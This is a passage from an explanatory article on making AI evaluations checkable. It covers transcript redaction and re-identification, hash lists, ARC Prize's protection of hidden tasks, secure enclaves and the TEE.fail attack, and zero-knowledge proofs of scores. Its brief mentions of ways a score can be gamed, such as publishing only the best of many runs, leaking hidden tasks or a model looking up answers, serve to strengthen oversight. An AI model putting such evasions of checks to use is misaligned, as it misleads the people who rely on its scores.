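The plaintiffs' most serious allegation is that OpenAI already had 78 million de-identified conversations while it was citing privacy as an obstacle. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and said the news organisations were trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected with the case (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). In March, Wang had ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs but put off an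 earlier request for sanctions (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). There appears to be no ruling yet on the July request.

Both sides in OpenAI's copyright suit have an interest in how they describe privacy. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy would not collect and keep so much data. But if OpenAI had kept nothing, nobody could have checked what ChatGPT wrote for its users.

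The case also affects people who test models, because a court order can override a provider's promise to delete their prompts, even if they don't know about the case. In May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI fought the order and has since restored users' control over their chats, according to its article *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

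### How can a tester publish transcripts without exposing people?

Redaction software removes names, addresses and numbers, but it misses some of them. If a tester has 10,000 transcripts with an average of three names each, a tool that catches 99% of the names would leave 300 in the published files. The tester can estimate the miss rate by marking the names in a sample by hand and comparing them with the tool's results. Sensitive transcripts also need a human reader.

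Even perfect redaction of names may not be enough. Suppose a published transcript reads: "I'm a midwife at [HOSPITAL] in [REGION]. I wear a hearing aid and have twins. Help me write to my manager." A colleague could guess the region from other details. If it has 600 midwives, of whom one in 30 has twins and one in 50 wears a hearing aid, and the two are unrelated, the expected number with both is

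600 × 1/30 × 1/50 = 0.4.

Anyone who fits the description is therefore probably the only one. The colleague would also learn what she had wanted to tell her manager.

A pseudonym can also expose a person if it stays the same across records. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, replacing each username with a number that linked all of that person's searches. Two New York Times reporters soon traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who had searched for local landscapers and for people with her surname. AOL withdrew the file, but copies had already spread. Testers should give a person a new pseudonym in each transcript unless the check requires linking that person's transcripts.

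AI has made it easy to infer personal details from what people write. The Zurich team had a model guess Reddit users' age, location and politics from their old posts, and anyone could do the same with published transcripts. Before publishing, a tester can use a model to try to identify the people in a sample, preferably running it on their own computer to keep the data there. If the model identifies no one, that is only weak evidence that the sample is safe to publish, because somebody who knows a person in it will have information that the model lacks.

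If redaction would remove what the checker needs, controlled access may work better. The tester keeps the full transcripts in an encrypted archive and lets a named checker read them under a written agreement that covers the purpose, copying and a deletion date. OpenAI says its controls on the 20 million conversations stop the Times from copying or printing material that is not directly relevant.

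Such controls can hamper the checker. To examine OpenAI's training data, the plaintiffs had to use the company's laptops in a single room in San Francisco. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said that OpenAI's engineers later erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI replied that the Times had requested the change that caused this and that no actual data was lost. An access agreement should specify who can change the machines and where the checker's work is stored.

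### A list of hashes for the private archive

Readers who see only redacted transcripts can't tell whether the tester also changed the answers or left out bad runs. A list of hashes, which are short strings that change when a file changes, lets an auditor check for both while the files stay private.

1. Right after the run, the tester numbers every file, including failed and abandoned runs, and adds a long random string to each.
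2. The tester computes a hash of each file and publishes the dated list.
3. The tester makes redacted copies, publishes them under the same numbers and adds their hashes to the list. The copies have different hashes from the originals because their contents differ.
4. An auditor opens the private archive, recomputes the hashes of the originals and compares each original with its public copy. Only personal details should have changed.

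If the public files skip from 061 to 063, readers can see that the tester held one back and ask why. Without the random string, someone who suspected that a short file contained only the name of one of a firm's 300 employees could hash all 300 names and look for a match. If a participant later asks for deletion, the tester can delete the file with its random string and mark the entry as removed.

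The list proves only that the files have not changed since it was published. A tester who edited the logs beforehand, or never saved the bad runs, would still have a list that matches the files. The provider's usage records are a better check for missing runs.

### How ARC Prize protects its questions

Test questions need protection for a different reason, to prevent contamination. ARC Prize sorts its tasks by how many outsiders see them. Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize uses the "semi-private" tasks to test commercial models, which means sending them to the companies' servers. Only a few trusted parties have access to the third set, which is private and used for its competition.

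ARC Prize has the companies sign zero-retention agreements, which forbid them to keep the tasks. It also turns off web search, since a model's search queries could leak a task. When it runs someone else's system, its staff check the code for hidden logging, and it rarely accepts systems that send data to a company it doesn't trust. It declines many test requests, partly to limit how often it sends the tasks outside the organization. It also refuses to let companies use repeated tests to improve a model, because they could learn from the scores alone which changes work on the hidden tasks.

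ARC Prize also watches for a shrinking gap between public and hidden scores, which can be a sign that the hidden tasks have leaked. For example, models might typically score 60% on the public tasks and 50% on the hidden ones, then 62% and 60% a year later. But the gap also shrinks when models can solve nearly everything in both sets. On ARC-AGI-3, where the hidden games are easier than the public ones, a leak would widen the gap. A checker therefore has to know which set is harder and how close the scores are to 100%.

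The last defence is to replace the benchmark, which ARC Prize does roughly once a year. This works even against leaks that nobody has noticed, but it is expensive, and scores on different versions are not comparable.

An individual tester can copy parts of this system. Providers generally reserve zero-retention agreements for approved business customers, but a tester can turn off web search, use an account whose data the provider does not train on, and keep some questions for a single final run. After that run, the tester should treat those questions as exposed. These measures depend on the provider keeping its promises, which the tester cannot confirm.

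### Secure hardware

Secure hardware can reduce the need for such promises. Some chips can set aside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area of encrypted memory that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The chip can also produce an attestation, a statement of which software it loaded, signed with a key built into the chip. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

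Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use these features to test a model when the developer and auditor don't trust each other:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image, creates an encryption key and signs an attestation that links the two.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the model so that only the enclave can open it, and the auditor does the same with the questions and the scoring code.
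3. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test in an isolated compartment and releases a single score.
4. It signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes this in a public log.
5. When somebody later uses the model through an enclave, the enclave checks that its hash matches the log and signs each answer.

The last step would have let Reflection 70B users confirm whether the private interface was running the published files, but Matt Shumer's side would have had to set it up.

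The prototype ran three benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on a version of Llama 3.1 8B compressed to fit the enclave. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of ordinary inference on a graphics processor (GPU), but its price table suggests that the true figure is about 48 times. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 with the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. The 21.7 figure matches the cost of running the model on an ordinary processor without an enclave, which was $2.61. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on MMLU, against 58.9% for the full model on a GPU, so a signed score for a compressed model does not show how well the full one performs.

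Most of that slowdown came from not using a GPU, and newer GPUs have their own secure modes. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% loss in speed on Nvidia's H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads on one machine with the security on and off. On the newer B200, security slowed the workloads by about 1% to 3%, but by 30% to 40% when software settings were poorly chosen. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in the confidential computing business, though Nvidia reports similarly small slowdowns. They did not test whether the protection resists attack.

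*Double Blind Evals* (November 2026) described the first test of this kind on a major company's closed model. Google and four other organisations ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, inside an H100 enclave. The set-up hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

The guarantee depends on the chip being secure. In October 2025, academics published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from secure Intel and AMD servers, including some keys that sign attestations. The attacker needs physical access to the machine. This matters for the Google test because it ran on Google's own cloud, so the company that was not supposed to see the questions controlled the building. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several makers' hardware. Forging a result would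 then require breaking all of them, but breaking any one would be enough to steal the questions or the model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. It convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. In South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, the secret is the model's weights, *W*. For *N* questions *x* with correct answers *y*, the developer proves that it knows weights for which

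H(W) = h and (number of questions where f(x, W) = y) / N = s.

Here f(x, W) is the model's answer, h is the published hash of the weights and s is the claimed score. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. It converts the model into a long list of arithmetic constraints and creates two keys from it, one for making proofs and one for checking them.
2. It runs the test in the normal way and saves each question and answer.
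3. For each answer, it computes a proof that the model with hash h gives this output for this question.
4. It publishes the proofs together. If it wants to keep the individual answers secret, it makes a further proof that they add up to the score.
5. Anyone with the checking key can verify the proofs. Users can later challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from the same model.

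The proofs are fast to check, but in 2024 they were extremely slow to make. For a toy language model with 250,000 parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), a proof covering a single token took 2,781 seconds to make and 2.69 seconds to check, and the proving key was 219 gigabytes. Proving the results of a test with 200 one-token answers would have taken more than six days on one machine.

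Estimates for useful models looked worse. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation for zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days to prove, after 23 days of preparation. The calculation multiplies zkLLM's 803 seconds per pass by 2,000 tokens. But *Sable* (2026) gives zkLLM's cost as 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token. At that rate, 803 seconds covers

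803 / (13 × 10⁹ × 30.2 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 2,045 tokens.

A single pass therefore seems to have covered about 2,000 tokens. Once an answer is complete, a prover can process all of it at once, so the proving time would be closer to 13 minutes than to 18 days.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* needs 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter and token on a 32-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take 31 to 48 seconds, and proving 200 such answers would take about two to three hours. Part of the gain comes from a better GPU. *Sable* does not yet hide the weights, but FlashProve does, and it takes a similar time per parameter and token on a different kind of model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) extends FlashProve to commercial services and requires the provider to commit to its weights before any proof begins, so the provider can't choose different weights for a particular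 proof.

Results also depend heavily on the machine and method. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) took about 104 seconds on an ordinary processor to prove 16 tokens from GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) needs only milliseconds, but its proofs reveal some of the model's weights, which a developer may not accept. In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still called zero-knowledge proofs prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters and chose secure hardware instead. The November results make that judgement look out of date, though nobody seems to have used a zero-knowledge proof for a published score on a leading model.

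| | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker has to trust | The chip maker and whoever has physical access | The mathematics and the software that builds the proof |
| Can it hide the weights from the checker? | Yes | Yes, in systems designed for it |
| Can it hide the questions from the developer? | Yes | No, if the developer runs the model |
| Cost in recent experiments | About 1% to 8% of speed on a well-configured GPU | Roughly half a minute or more for a long answer from a 32-billion-parameter model |

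An individual can't use either method on a closed model without the developer's help. With open weights, it is usually simpler to publish the set-up and let the checker rerun the model.

### A proven score on a bad test

Both methods can show that a particular model got a particular score on a particular set of questions, but not that the test measured the right thing. South and colleagues accept that a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". For example, the Apple team could have attached a valid proof to its River Crossing results, even though the puzzle has no solution with six pairs and a three-seat boat.

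A proof of the score also doesn't show whether the model saw the questions during training, or whether the developer ran 20 tests and published only the best result. The enclave in *Attestable Audits* releases one number and no transcripts, so nobody would notice a model looking up the answers or a scoring script marking correct answers wrong. The auditor can write the scoring code to also release a few redacted transcripts, if the developer agrees before the run.
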